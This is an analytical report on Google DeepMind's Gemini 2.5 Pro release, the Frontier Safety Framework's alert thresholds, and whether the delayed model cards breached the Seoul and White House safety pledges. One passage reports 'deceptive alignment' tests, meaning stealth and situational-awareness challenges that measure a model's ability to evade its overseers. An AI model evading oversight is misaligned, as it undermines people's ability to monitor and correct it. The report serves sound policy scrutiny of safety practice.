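# Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 releases and what its early-warning alert thresholds commit it to

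## The models, the framework and the pledges at issue

Google develops the Gemini family of AI models through its research division, Google DeepMind. On 25 March 2025 it released one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public free of charge, before publishing any findings on whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. The first safety document followed 22 days later, on 16 April, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a paper by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. Google had labelled the release "experimental", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". In August 2025 some 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking pledges it had made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

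A second dispute concerns Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for detecting and handling severe risks from its strongest models. Google tests these models for dangerous abilities and sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below the level of ability it regards as critical. Gemini 2.5 Pro and several later models reached such a threshold. The framework can be read as requiring Google to apply safeguards at that point, or only to draw up a plan for doing so. Google has changed the relevant wording more than once.

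The first dispute is about when Google informed the public and how much it disclosed, and the second is about what its own rules require it to do. A company that tests and protects a model well still breaches procedure if it publishes the results late. The breach is one of substance if the company releases the model without a safeguard its rules required, even if it publishes everything that day. Evidence of one breach is not evidence of the other, so a late document does not show that a dangerous model was released without safeguards.

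### The models and their safety documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large language model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Google released it in several versions with confusing names. In a May 2025 model card, Google DeepMind renamed the version it had called "Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)" to a newer one. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computation on hard problems, followed in August 2025 with its own model card.

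A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, not what it will do for an ordinary user. Testers begin with threat modelling, in which they work out how a person might cause severe harm and where a model could help. For Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, Google DeepMind built its weapons scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. Testers then give the model tasks drawn from the scenarios, often with extra software and tools, because an attacker would use them too. They are looking for "uplift", the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model compared with having no generative AI. Google described its estimates of the harm itself as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". The tests therefore yield a judgement about risk, even when the score on a given task is exact.

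Most outsiders cannot repeat such tests, so they depend on what the developer publishes. The short form of that disclosure is the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the cards are meant to give essential information about a model, including its known limitations, the steps taken to reduce risk and its safety performance. Google's technical reports are longer and closer to academic papers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also issued a separate report on the tests it ran under the framework. These documents can appear weeks apart and differ greatly in detail, so a statement that Google "reported" on a model is unclear unless it names the document.

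### How the framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines *critical capability levels*, levels of ability at which a model, "absent mitigation measures", may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by identifying the main routes to such harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need. A model reaches one of the cyberattack levels if it helps so much with high-impact attacks that their overall cost falls to a tenth or less. Other levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and models that speed up AI research itself.

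An *early warning evaluation* is a dangerous-capability test, run periodically, that shows how close a model is to a critical level. The *alert threshold* is set far enough below the critical level that a model should not get from one to the other between evaluations. In Google's wording, it flags when a critical level "may be reached before the evaluations are run again". A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level.

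When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a *response plan*. The plan can draw on two kinds of *safeguards*, which Google also calls "mitigations". Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it and closing the accounts of those who abuse it. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy. A thief who obtains the weights can remove most of the other protections. The argument over alert thresholds is about whether reaching one obliges Google DeepMind to start putting safeguards in place, or only to plan how it would do so if the model became more capable.

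The last element is the *safety case*, which Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks tied to a model's critical capability levels have fallen to an acceptable level. Under version 2.0, a Google governance body has to find that argument adequate before the model becomes generally available. A model that has reached only an alert threshold does not need a safety case, so not having one is no breach of the framework, and any complaint about such a model has to rest on the response plan.

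Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a lower tier, the *tracked capability level*, for abilities that risk "significant but not severe" harm. Google defines alert thresholds only for critical capability levels, so the new tier has none.

The comparison with a river gauge fails in one respect, because anyone can read the gauge, whereas Google designs the tests, runs most of them, sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the 2026 version an improvement but found that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google is not unusual in this. By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies of the same kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous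 abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

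The commitments are voluntary by their own wording, and they include no penalty for breaches and no body to rule on them. If Google broke them, it would be breaking a public promise, but it would face no legal consequence under the commitments themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the announcement but added that they would "have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

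The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments, three of which matter most to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Commitment I commits companies to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, and to do so "before deploying" it as well as afterwards. Where appropriate, they should also take account of tests by their own staff and by outsiders, who may include independent evaluators, a company's home government and other bodies which that government considers suitable. A definition at the end says the home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, is covered only by the broader wording.

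Commitment VII is to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". Companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would expose sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate.

Under commitment VIII, companies are to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", a company could keep this commitment without letting any government test its model, as long as it said so openly. It could also break the commitment by refusing to confirm that a government had been involved.

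None of the three commitments sets a deadline for publication. Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google says it carried one out. The argument that Google published too late has to rest either on commitment VII, read as requiring transparency within a reasonable time, or on a passage in the preamble in which the signatories affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". That passage comes closest to describing a model card, but it sets no deadline either. PauseAI makes a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating "the spirit" of commitment I but alleging an explicit violation only of commitment VIII.

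Commitment II of the Seoul pledges has companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to crossing them, which Google does with alert thresholds. Under commitment IV, they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories also undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Google had published its first version four days before the Seoul announcement, and it published the second on 4 February 2025, hoping to add to the progress made at Seoul. The preamble lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

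### Timeline, May 2024 to October 2026

Each model has to be judged against the version of the framework that was current at its release. That was version 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Version 3.1 of the framework came out two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the matching number is a coincidence. The earliest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), did not yet use the term "alert threshold" and referred instead to a "pass" condition in the early warning evaluations.

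Google also does not always release a model to the public when it announces it. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld the model from the general public for the time being. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to more than ninety pages, with separate sections on independent outside testing. Google announced the next model in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) 13 days before general access, which Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) dates to 10 November.

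| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Framework 1.0 |
| 21 May 2024 | Google and 15 other companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework 2.0, the first to use the term "alert threshold" |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental opens to the public |
| 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, with the first model card |
| 28 April 2025 | Revised card, with a first mention of outside testers |
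| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06), with an updated card |
| 1 August 2025 | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| 22 September 2025 | Framework 3.0, with a new critical level for harmful manipulation |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, with a separate framework report |
| February 2026 | Model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework 3.1, with tracked capability levels and a glossary |
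| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon goes to selected cybersecurity partners |
| October 2026 | Safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 October 2026 | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon |

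## Whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on Tuesday 25 March 2025. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called it "our most advanced model for complex tasks" and reported that it had gone straight to the top of LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. Anyone could use it that day in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Google's models, and subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost $19.99 a month in the United States, could select it in the Gemini app. On Saturday 29 March, Google opened the model to the app's free users, a much larger audience. Li, in *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*, called the move "rather unexpected".

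Google published no safety document on either date. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's August 2025 account of the exchange, Doshi said Google releases experimental versions in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before its production launch. Doshi said Google would publish the model card at that launch, and that the card would describe safety tests the company had already run.

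### Google's argument and the critics' reply

Doshi's explanation assumes that Google owes the public a safety document when it deploys a model, and that an experimental release is not a deployment. On those assumptions, Google did not yet owe one when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available. In TIME's account, Doshi spoke of a production launch and did not discuss the word "deploying" in the Seoul commitments. The explanation rebuts the charge of a broken pledge only if "deploying" a model means launching it in production.

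Critics argue that an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The blogger thezvi, in an early review titled *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, acknowledged the "experimental" label but called the launch "a rather widespread release". The parliamentarians who signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) wrote that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that releases a vehicle and invites the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, since Google says it had tested the model before the release. Prior testing is relevant to whether a release is safe, but a model released to the public has still been deployed even if it was tested first.

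Doshi's description of the rollout as limited doesn't fit the facts well. Five days before the TechCrunch interview, Google had opened the model to free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". If it mainly wanted feedback, it could have gotten that from a far smaller group.

The release had other limits. Kavukcuoglu promised that paid access with higher rate limits for "scaled production use" would follow in the coming weeks, so a business could not yet build a large service on the model. Vertex AI, Google's platform for corporate customers, did not offer it at first. Such limits matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to rely on a model, but they have much less effect on the risks that dangerous-capability tests address, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can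 use a capable model without any assurance from Google that it will remain available.

If Google had completed the tests before 25 March, it could have published the results that day. A developer may reasonably prefer not to write up a version it expects to replace within weeks, but only for convenience. By August Google was using a different defence. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and pointed to the safety checks its models undergo. The statement, as TIME quotes it, does not use the "experimental" label.

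### What Google meant by "experimental" and "preview"

In developer documentation that lists models from November 2024, Google described experimental models as "not for production use" and said it might replace one with another without notice. It did not guarantee that any of them would become a stable model. On the same page, Google wrote that these models were "available for all users", so the "experimental" label did not restrict who could use them.

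Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's label from "experimental" to "preview" before it changed the model. Its developer release notes list a "public experimental" model on 25 March and a "public preview" version "with billing enabled" on 4 April. Both model names end in 03-25, and PauseAI considers the two versions essentially the same. Google DeepMind also treated them as one model when it renamed the versions in May. PauseAI dates the preview to 16 April, the day of the first model card, but the release notes show that developers could pay for it 12 days earlier.

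From 4 April, Google was selling access to a model under a name without the word "experimental", but it still had not published a card. Google could reply that a preview is not a production launch either, since it warned in its documentation from the Gemini 2.0 period that a preview model "may not be suitable for production use". On that reading, Google published the card of 16 April before Doshi's explanation required it to. This counts in Google's favour, but it also shows that Google could publish a card for an unfinished model. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google deferred only the detailed technical report, which it promised after the 2.5 series became generally available.

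The meaning of "preview" has since changed. In its 2026 documentation, Google describes a preview model as one that "may be used for production", typically with billing. The same page lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview among the models Google has shut down, so a version can be launched and retired while still labeled a preview. If Google treated such previews as not yet generally available, a safety rule that began at general availability would never apply to them.

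### "Deploying" in Google's public pledges

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published at Seoul defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". Readers therefore have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning to interpret the companies' promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model. The critics have the better case on that meaning, since people usually call a product deployed once the public is using it.

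The assessment that Google says it completed before 25 March would satisfy commitment I whether or not an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publication in either case. The idea that a safety document is due at deployment comes from Google's own account of when it issues model cards.

The critics have a stronger case under an older pledge. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that this pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. It applies to public releases, and Google's own release notes called the experimental model "public". But this pledge was also voluntary, and Nolan and Kahn mention no deadline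 in it.

### Deployment in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework

Google's own framework is more precise about deployment, though it uses the term to decide when internal checks must happen. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, requires a safety case to be reviewed only before a "general availability deployment". Footnote 8 defines that term as covering "public deployments intended for production use" without "significant user or use restrictions". Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was public, and by 29 March there was little restriction on who could use it. But Google's documentation described experimental models as unfit for production, so on this definition the model was not generally available.

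That supports Google on the timing of the review, but it undercuts the claim that an experimental release is not a deployment. Specifying public deployments "intended for production use" implies that public deployments can have other purposes. In version 2.0's terms, an experimental model open to everyone is most naturally a public deployment that falls short of general availability.

The definition also left a gap. Suppose Google had built a model at the critical level for CBRN weapons, one that could substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Version 2.0 would have required Google to develop safeguards and a safety case, but the governance body had to approve the safety case only before general availability. Google could arguably have called the model experimental, opened it to the whole public and held the review weeks later, even though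 an attacker would have had the same access as after a full launch.

"Arguably" is needed because version 2.0 contains another check. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, governance bodies must approve a response plan, which may put deployment on hold until adequate safeguards are ready. A model at the critical level should already have triggered this process. But version 2.0 does not require the approval to come before an experimental release.

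There is no evidence that Google used the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TIME, the revised model card of 28 April reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The model therefore needed no safety case, and Google did not avoid a review by calling it "experimental".

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, closed the gap by changing the wording. It allows "external deployments" of a model at a critical level for misuse only after the responsible governance function has found the safety case adequate. Google did not define "external deployments", but it listed the scope of a deployment among the factors a safety case may consider, and noted that "small scale and private deployments" may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones. A private trial therefore counts as a deployment, and its small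 size can be part of the argument that it is safe. For models that reach a critical level in AI research, Google extended the review to large-scale internal use.

Google also tied its testing more closely to release. Under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", with no link to a launch date. In version 3.0, it committed to conducting a risk assessment "for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Version 3.1 (2026) replaced "for" with "prior to", making clear that the assessment comes before deployment.

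The glossary in version 3.1 finally defines external deployments, as "model releases to entities outside of Google". These include "general purpose releases to the broader public" and *low-risk external deployments*, which are small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. Under footnote 4, Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance function first finds the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a tracked or critical level. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). A launch like that might qualify as low-risk if the group is small enough.

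A free release to the general public could not qualify, whatever its label. If version 3.1 had applied in March 2025 and the model was new, Google would have had to complete a full assessment before opening Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public. Google's descriptions differ slightly on whether the model was new. Kavukcuoglu credited "a significantly enhanced base model", while the April model card described it as the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series. A later version of an existing model needs a new assessment only if its new abilities could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks.

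The table shows how each text applies to four kinds of release. The Seoul column shows whether a company must assess the risks before the release. The framework columns are for a new model that has reached a critical level for misuse, and show whether a governance body must approve its safety case before the release. General availability corresponds to a "stable" model in Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, which is a public version that Google supports for production use.

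| Release | Seoul: "before deploying" | Version 2.0: "general availability" | Version 3.0: "external deployments" | Version 3.1: "external deployments", with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few trusted testers | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, but Google may skip the full capability assessment |
| Free experimental release open to all | Yes, on the ordinary meaning | Arguably no | Yes | Yes, with a full assessment |
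| Paid preview | Yes, on the ordinary meaning | Depends on whether Google intends it for production | Yes | Yes, with a full assessment |
| General availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a full assessment |

Version 2.0 is the only version in which a public release's label affects whether it counts as deployment. The later wording is closer to what the parliamentarians had asked Google to do, which was to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed. Version 3.0 appeared 24 days after their letter, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused the change. Google mentions no critics in either later version, and it lists the new glossary in version 3.1's change log without giving a reason for it.

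The parliamentarians also wanted a timetable for publishing safety reports, which the new definitions don't address. They govern what Google must do internally before a release. Google could follow version 3.1 exactly and still open a model to the public 22 days before publishing its first model card.

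## What Google reported about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after the model's release and contained no results from dangerous-capability tests. Google added the results in a later revision, where it also disclosed that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. How late Google was depends on which of these documents counts and whether any of its pledges set a deadline.

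### The documents, April to July 2025

Google dated the first model card 16 April 2025. Most of its seven pages covered training, benchmark scores and ordinary content safety. Google mentioned the framework's tests in one bullet, in a list of the kinds of evaluation it used, and gave no scores or indication of how close the model had come to a critical capability level. Besides the later technical report, Google promised reports on dangerous-capability tests "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

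Even the ordinary safety figures were hard to interpret. Google gave them only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. It reported that violations of its content rules in text conversations had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but not how common they were. In the May version of the card, Google put the fall for the same model at 7 points and the improvement on image prompts at 0.8 points, down from 4.2. It said that it had switched to "new and improved evaluations" and that the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

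On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google revised the model card to mention outside testers and the "significant" gains in hacking that TIME reported.

Google published the next version on 9 May, 45 days after the model's release. More than half of its 17 pages are about the framework. In it, Google reported results in four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", which here means a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade its overseers. The model had not reached a critical capability level in any of them. But it had reached the alert threshold for the level covering help with high-impact cyberattacks, and Google thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach the level itself.

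The evidence behind the other verdicts varied in strength. Experts who graded the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics often found them more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, but the model did not consistently help users get through the hardest steps. Google ran no graded test of this kind on chemical weapons, although its outside testers covered chemistry. Google answered "likely no" on whether the model could substantially speed up AI research. It had no dedicated test for that capability level yet, so it inferred the answer from research-engineering tasks on which the model achieved roughly 10–30% of expert human performance. In the deceptive alignment tests, the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges.

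Google's 9 May card also covered the newer preview version, 05-06. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on that version and otherwise relied on the results for the March one. Judging by the version number, 05-06 was released on 6 May, so this time the card came three days after the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June 2025, 84 days after the experimental release. The detailed technical report came out that month, according to PauseAI's timeline, and Google posted it as a preprint in July. Google again stated in the report that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any area. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of all its cards, dates the finished model's card 27 June, 94 days after the experimental release. The index gives only the latest date for each card, so it does not show the April and May versions.

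### When the public learned of the alert

Google stated in the 9 May card that the model had reached the alert threshold, but it almost certainly first disclosed this on 28 April. In the May card, Google labelled the passages about the 05-06 version as updates, but not the paragraph announcing the alert. The updates included a correction to a chart of AI research results and replacements for some older deceptive alignment scores, so an earlier version of the card must already have had a section on the framework's results. The 16 April card had no such section, which leaves the 28 April revision. TIME's description of that revision is also consistent with this.

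The public therefore used the model for 34 days before it could learn of the finding. Free users of the Gemini app waited 30 days, and developers who paid for the preview waited 24. If the alert first appeared on 9 May, the longest wait was 45 days. The "almost a month" in PauseAI's complaint runs only to the 16 April card, so it leaves out the next 12 days, after which Google disclosed the most important result.

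Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level, so the framework did not bar its release. But the delay deprived outsiders of a warning about cyberattacks. Such a warning is most useful to the people who defend computer systems, who could have spent those weeks preparing.

### Whether Google ran the tests before release

Google has repeatedly said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but it has been less clear about which tests it meant. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". In Google's model cards, development evaluations are checks that Google runs during and after training. In assurance evaluations, staff outside the development team check the model's behaviour against Google's safety policies before the company decides whether to release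 it. The framework's dangerous-capability tests are separate, and the spokesperson did not mention them.

Google came closer to a clear claim in the 16 April card, where it wrote that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release" and included the framework's tests in the list that followed. But the card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, so "release" could mean the preview rather than the experimental launch of 25 March. By 9 May, Google had removed the words "prior to release" and moved the framework's tests from the list to a separate sentence, without stating when they took place. These changes may be only editorial, but no later version of the claim is as strong as the April one.

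Google also explained in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that one round of tests can support that inference until the next, and version 2.0 of the framework did not tie the tests to a launch. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the Gemini 2.0 results and tested the new model afterwards. In that case, on 25 March Google itself may not have known about the alert.

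The inference was correct, since the new model ended up above the alert threshold and below the critical level. But the available evidence does not show whether Google ran the dangerous-capability tests before or after it released the model to the public. Google could settle this by publishing the test dates, and the answer affects how well it kept its Seoul pledge to assess risks before deployment. The development and assurance evaluations were an assessment of some kind, but they mainly measured whether the model followed content rules, so their results are little evidence of how much it could help a skilled attacker.

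### Testing, publishing and publishing on time

Critics of the release tend to conflate three duties: testing a model before release, publishing the results, and publishing them by a certain date. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) contrasts Google's Seoul promise to "publicly report" on its models with the missing model card in March. But a company that publishes nothing on release day has not yet broken a promise to publish unless the promise set a deadline.

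Google made its most demanding reporting pledge at the White House in July 2023. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer from the week of the release, quotes the pledge at length. Google promised to report on its major releases and to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The safety evaluations it reported were to include those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". When it announced the commitments, the White House also said that the companies would test their systems before release.

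The 16 April card fell short of this. It included safety evaluations and a short account of the model's limitations, but no dangerous-capability results, no discussion of bias and no findings from adversarial testing. The exception for irresponsible disclosures does little to excuse these omissions, because Google published its dangerous-capability results 12 days later and so evidently considered it responsible to do so.

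In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and Google committed to comply with it. Under the code, according to Nolan and Kahn, companies should publicly report their advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They should also identify and reduce risks before deployment. The Seoul preamble has a nearly identical passage on reporting. Neither passage mentions dangerous-capability tests. The April card mostly met both, since it gave benchmark scores, known limitations and intended uses, but it had little on inappropriate uses. Seoul's commitment VII also calls for transparency about how a company carries out its risk assessments, but the card only listed the kinds of test.

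| Pledge | Test before release | Publish findings | Publish by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | Yes, including dangerous capabilities where responsible | No |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, on capabilities, limitations and uses | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, in similar words, with transparency about risk assessment | No |

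The best argument for an implied deadline comes from the White House text, which calls for a report for each public release, including the results of tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A reader who gets those results a month after deployment can't use them to judge beforehand whether the company should go ahead. On that reading, Google was late. But the pledge gives no date, so the argument rests on its purpose, and a company could read the wording more narrowly.

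Without a set deadline, a developer may never publish a report. Google DeepMind's index of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". Google argued in April 2025 that a model card is due at the production launch. By that rule, it would never have to publish a card for a model that stays experimental.

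### The critics of the April card

Two days after the card appeared, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that critics were still dissatisfied. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the card gave too little information, weeks after the model's release, to verify whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, who co-founded the advocacy group Secure AI Project, doubted that Google was committed to timely safety evaluations. According to the article's Polish edition, Dataconomy's *Eksperci twierdzą, że raport bezpieczeństwa Gemini 2.5 jest zbyt cienki* (2025), Woodside said Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also not published a report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had announced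 the week before, though a spokesperson said one was coming "soon".

If Woodside's dates are right, Google had reported no such results since June 2024, including those from the Gemini 2.0 tests that gave it confidence in Gemini 2.5. On 25 March, outsiders therefore could not check the new model or Google's grounds for trusting it.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He offered two possible explanations for the missing results, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google might not have finished its safety testing, even after the release, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was open to all its users.

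The revision of 28 April is evidence against such a policy, because Google published the results while the model was still a preview. Google may have finished the tests before the release and taken five weeks to write them up, or it may have finished some of them only in April. The results appeared 12 days after a card that promised a report "coming soon", which is consistent with both explanations.

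Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", after the final version became available. The April card put the dangerous-capability results on a separate schedule. This approach is somewhat reasonable, because models in a family share much of their design and a detailed report on each preview would soon be out of date. The framework's tests also ran at intervals rather than for every launch.

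The reply is weak because the alert concerned a model already in public use. If Google had published only one full report per family, and nothing on dangerous capabilities before it, the public would have waited at least 84 days to learn of the alert. Google instead published the results in the model card in the middle of the preview period, so the schedule for the technical report did not prevent it from publishing them sooner.

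The critics were largely right about the card's content at the time, though the complaint that Google had left out the framework goes slightly too far, since the card names it in one bullet. Later revisions fixed much of the problem with the content, but could not change the fact that the card was late. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compared seven developers, rated the detail of Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as "moderate". It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus, which had more than ten evaluations, as "high", and DeepSeek had reported nothing for its R1 model.

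What other companies did in those weeks only partly supports the charge that Google had fallen behind them. Transformer noted that OpenAI had first released its Deep Research tool without a safety report, and Kahn and Nolan found Meta's card for Llama 4 similar to Google's in length and detail. OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the day of Google's first card and had published a safety report for them by the following day. Those two are the fairer comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among OpenAI's most capable models.

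Bankston also worried that "once per model family" would leave specialised versions without their own safety results. This has not happened with model cards, at least, since Google DeepMind's index has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, several versions of Flash and many others.

### Later models

Google has published its model cards much faster since. In May 2025 it announced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but held back the general release, saying it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and consult safety experts. Subscribers to its most expensive plan got the model on 1 August, and the model card has the same date. This was four weeks before the parliamentarians sent their letter, so the letter cannot have caused the change, although the criticism in April might have.

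Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, again with a card of the same date. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than before, by which it mainly meant training data, distribution and intended uses. Google DeepMind published the dangerous-capability results in a separate framework report dated only "November 2025", so they came at most 12 days after the release. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the full results now appear in safety reports and the model cards summarise them.

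The time between Gemini 4 Argon's release and its model card depends on whether release means access for selected cybersecurity defenders or for the public. Google began giving the defenders access on 30 September 2026, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that their version would lack the usual guardrails on cyber tasks, while Google continued to strengthen the safeguards for everyone else. Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to the public on 13 October. The model card has the same date, 13 days after the defenders began getting access. A post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), went up two hours after the announcement. The full safety and security report is dated October without a day, so it came at most 18 days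 after the public release.

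## The UK parliamentarians' letter and the role of outside testers

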